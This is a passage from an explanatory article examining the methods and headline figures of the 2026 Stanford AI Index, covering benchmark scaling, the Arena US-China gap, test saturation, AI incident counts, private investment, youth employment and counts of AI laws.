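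The home page gives no conflict-of-interest rule, such as when a member should stay out of a chapter, though Stanford or the committee may have one elsewhere. The chapter credits suggest that practice has changed. In 2022, three of the six people credited on the AI ethics chapter worked at the AI developers Anthropic, Microsoft or Cohere. In 2026, none of the four committee members with ties to AI developers was credited on responsible AI or policy, but that may be because they helped with the subjects they knew best. Niebles and Shoham are credited on the technical performance chapter, where their companies' interests could also matter.

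## What the 2026 edition measured: AI progress, investment and policy

The ninth edition of the AI Index came out in April 2026. Most of its figures cover 2025, though some benchmark scores run to March 2026. Readers can easily misread several of its headline numbers if they don't know how the Index team produced them.

### Scoring AI against people

In Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the report's second chapter, the Index team puts very different benchmarks on one chart by comparing each with human performance. They take the year's best model score and divide it by a human score on the same test:

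Scaled score = best model's score ÷ human baseline × 100

A value of 105% means that the model did 5% better than the people. The last column of this table shows the formula's result for four of the chapter's tests.

| Benchmark | Task | Best model | People | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 93.0% | 81.2% (experts) | 115% |
| MMMU | College-level questions with charts and diagrams | 88.2% | 88.6% (best human expert) | 99.6% |
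| OSWorld | Tasks on a real computer | 66.3% | about 72% (computer science students) | 92% |
| ClockBench | Reading analogue clocks | 50.6% | 90.1% | 56% |

The human baseline depends on who took the test. The best expert's score on MMMU is a harder standard than students' scores on OSWorld, but matching either would appear as 100% on the chart.

The report's opening takeaways also mix scaled and raw scores. Performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a year. The best model on the public leaderboard in February 2026 solved 76.8% of the problems, so the baseline is presumably around 80%.

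The OSWorld takeaway gives the raw share of tasks completed, which rose from about 12% to 66%. As a percentage of the human baseline, the rise would be from 17% to 92%. Comparing the two takeaways directly would make AI seem much further behind people at using a computer than at fixing software, when the real difference was fairly small.

### The 2.7% lead over China

The figure for the US lead comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like chess ratings. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point gap is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

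The percentage means little, because the zero point of a chess-style rating is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model, the lead would shrink to 1.6% although nothing about the models had changed. It is more useful to convert the gap into a chance of winning a vote, using the standard chess formula:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

So voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. By comparison, OpenAI's best model led Google's by 205 points in early 2023, enough to win about 76% of votes.

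Stanford HAI concludes that the gap between the United States and China has "effectively closed". That is reasonable for everyday chatbot answers, but results on the chapter's other tests are mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, the best Chinese model was one percentage point behind the best American model. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, American models produced the top 15 results.

Arena's votes also reflect what people like, which isn't always correct. Singh and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers could test several versions of a model on the site and that training on Arena-style data raised a model's scores there.

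### When a test becomes too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. For example, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, were about one percentage point apart on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten answer choices per question, they were nine points apart. By early 2026 MMLU-Pro was becoming saturated too, with the top 15 models within just over four points of each other.

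Researchers respond by writing harder tests, but models are catching up quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,700 expert-level questions, the best score rose from under 10% to 38.3% in a year.

Faulty questions make saturation worse. If 5% of a test's answers are wrong, a perfect model would score about 95%, and small differences between models near that level would mean very little. Stanford HAI reports that up to 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are invalid, but this is probably a misreading of the underlying research. The chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that reviewers found to be faulty, not the share of the whole test. The 42 may even be a count, since 42 out of 50 is 84%, the highest precision the chapter gives for this method of finding faulty questions.

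The chapter's main weakness is that it depends on developers' own results. The Index team takes scores from leaderboards, public repositories and company announcements, and "assumes that company-reported results are accurate", though it warns that independent testers have sometimes found worse performance than developers reported. Developers can use unusual prompts that favour their own model, or train it, even by accident, on the test questions.

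The team avoids some of these problems in places. Its SWE-bench Verified chart includes only models that ran with the same supporting software. It also reports on MathArena, where researchers test models on mathematics contests soon after they take place, which leaves less time for the questions to enter training data.

The chapter's account of AI progress in mathematics is now out of date. In April 2026, Stanford HAI wrote that leading models were still well below humans at writing rigorous proofs. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson described the release that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

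### Evidence on safety

The Index's main count of harm comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Human editors check each submission, which improves the records but slows the work. The database is also skewed towards English-language news and incidents that attract a lot of attention.

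The number of AI incidents counted depends heavily on the method. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches news in several languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

Both counts have risen sharply, so the trend is more credible than either total. But neither measures risk per use, so recorded incidents can rise even if each system becomes safer, as long as people use AI more and journalists write about it more. In a survey by McKinsey and the Index team, the share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had incidents, however, the share reporting three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

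The team also checked which results developers had published for seven leading models on nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible-AI benchmarks, the latter covering subjects such as bias, security and truthfulness. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results but only five of the 63 possible responsible-AI results, three of them for Claude Opus 4.5.

Stanford HAI adds that the missing results do not prove developers ignored safety, because developers also run internal tests. But they rarely publish those tests in a form outsiders can compare. Some kinds of safety are also hard to measure with one benchmark. For example, a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one.

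Developers also became less open in 2025 about how they build their models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies' disclosures out of 100, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing resources and the effects of models after release.

### Private investment

Private investment is money that private investors put into AI companies. It excludes government spending, and would also exclude what an established company such as Google spends on AI from its own revenue. The data probably come from Quid, because Quid's contact for the report, Heather English, is credited on the economy chapter.

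Investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the US in 2025, about 23.1 times the $12.4 billion they put into AI in China. Lynch gives a world total of $344.7 billion, so the US received about 83% of it.

The ratio is accurate for private money but misleading as a comparison of national effort, because the Chinese government also invests through guidance funds, which the state sets up to earn a return while supporting national priorities. According to Lynch, these funds invested an estimated $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, but that total covers many industries besides AI.

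That is an average of $38 billion a year. If a quarter of it, or $9.5 billion, went to AI, adding that to China's private investment would give $21.9 billion and lower the ratio from 23 to 13. The quarter is an assumption, and spending probably varied a lot from year to year. The US would still be far ahead, but nobody can calculate the size of its lead from the private figures alone.

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) counts about $20.4 billion in US public spending on AI from 2013 to 2024, including about $5.9 billion in 2024. This spending is too small to change the comparison with China much.

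The team also counts $3.7 billion in public contracts for the UK and several other European countries over the same 12 years. This figure excludes grants, which make up $15.9 billion of the $20.4 billion American total. American contracts alone came to $3.9 billion, close to the European figure, but the comparison is rough because European records often give a contract's maximum value rather than what the government spent. The team therefore presents the two regions separately.

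### Consumer value and young workers

Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026. The figure measures benefit rather than sales, since many people use the tools for free. It probably comes from *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), a paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and three colleagues, which the report cites.

Brynjolfsson and Collis have valued other free digital services by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give one up for a month. If they used that method here, the annual total would be the average answer multiplied by the number of users and by 12.

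A rough check suggests the average is high. Stanford HAI puts US adoption of generative AI at 28.3%, which would be about 96 million people in a population of 340 million. Divided among them, $172 billion a year is about $150 each per month. A small number of people who depend on AI at work could raise the average well above what a typical user would ask for to give it up. People's answers may also differ from what they would actually accept, although researchers can reduce this gap by paying some participants to give up the service.

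The report's clearest sign of harm to workers is that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20% from 2024, while the number of older developers grew. The likely source of this finding is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who all have credits on the economy chapter.

The contrast between age groups makes a general collapse in demand for software an unlikely explanation. It doesn't prove that AI caused the fall, since companies often stop hiring beginners first when they cut costs. The report also cites a 2026 paper by Frank and colleagues, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, and a decline that began that early would need at least one other cause. Lynch's claim that workforce disruption "has moved from prediction to reality" is too confident for this evidence.

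An annual report is also slow to show changes in hiring. By October 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab had created dashboards that track AI's effects on employment much more closely, as Adam Hadhazy reported in *Tracking AI's Real-Time Footprint On The Labor Market*. They should make it easier to see whether employment among young developers keeps falling.

### Strategies and AI sovereignty

The Index team builds on data from the consultancy Oxford Insights to track national AI strategies. More than half of the strategies that countries adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies. The data record whether a government has published a strategy, not whether the government has carried it out, so Stanford HAI advises readers to treat them as "policy intent rather than actual progress".

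Many of these governments want "AI sovereignty", the ability to decide for themselves how AI is built, used and governed. The team divides this into five parts, each with a different measure: computing infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent.

For infrastructure, the 2026 edition uses Epoch AI's data to count large AI supercomputers that are fully or partly publicly owned. China had 85 in 2025. Europe and Central Asia went from three in 2018 to 44 in 2025, while South Asia had two. For data, it counts rules that keep data inside a country or restrict its transfer abroad. East Asia and the Pacific had 77 such rules by 2024, and North America had three. For models, it counts releases. The US had 1,618 by 2025, and China had 849.

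These numbers measure countries' AI activity better than their control over the technology. A country can own a supercomputer and still depend on American chips, which a single company in Taiwan makes. OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia are also helping build what some governments call national AI infrastructure. A simple count of supercomputers ignores their size, and the model data omit the small language models that researchers in sub-Saharan Africa have built.

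Counting data rules can be misleading. North America has only three, but the US mostly prefers data to move freely because its companies benefit from that, so having few restrictions can be a sign of a strong position.

### Counting laws

The 2026 AI Index counts national laws in the G20 group of large economies, using data from Digital Policy Alert, a digital policy database. Between 2016 and 2025 the US passed 25 AI-related laws, South Korea 17, France and Japan ten each, and China one.

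A count of laws passed by legislatures would understate how much China regulates AI, because it would leave out rules issued by regulators, such as the mandatory rules for labelling AI-generated content issued in March 2025. The country chart also has no entry for the European Union, although the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI across all its member states.

Stanford HAI warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones, and that a large law with several AI provisions counts only once. The figures aren't directly comparable with those in the 2025 edition because the team changed its method.

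American states passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2020. The team searched all 50 state legislatures' websites and counted laws whose final text included the phrase "artificial intelligence". This method is consistent and easy to check, but it would miss a law that regulated "automated decisions" without using the phrase.

The count of AI laws also combines laws with opposite aims. California passed a law in 2025 that requires developers of large models to disclose their safety procedures, while Montana passed one that limits the government's power to restrict the use of computers and AI. Each would add one to the count. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI in 2024 but later delayed its main compliance dates to mid-2026, so the law could appear in the statistics long before anyone had to comply with it.

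The count of federal AI regulations has the same problem, since a higher count can mean fewer restrictions on AI companies. It rose from one in 2016 to 58 in 2025, even though the Trump administration was trying to reduce regulation. The team's examples for 2025 include an order to remove barriers to AI development and an export rule that the administration cancelled in May.

In September 2026, nearly a year after California's governor signed the disclosure law, Rob Reich of Stanford and Deirdre Mulligan of Berkeley published recommendations to the state's technology department on how to implement it, according to *Regulation, Policy, Governance*, Stanford HAI's list of its policy work.
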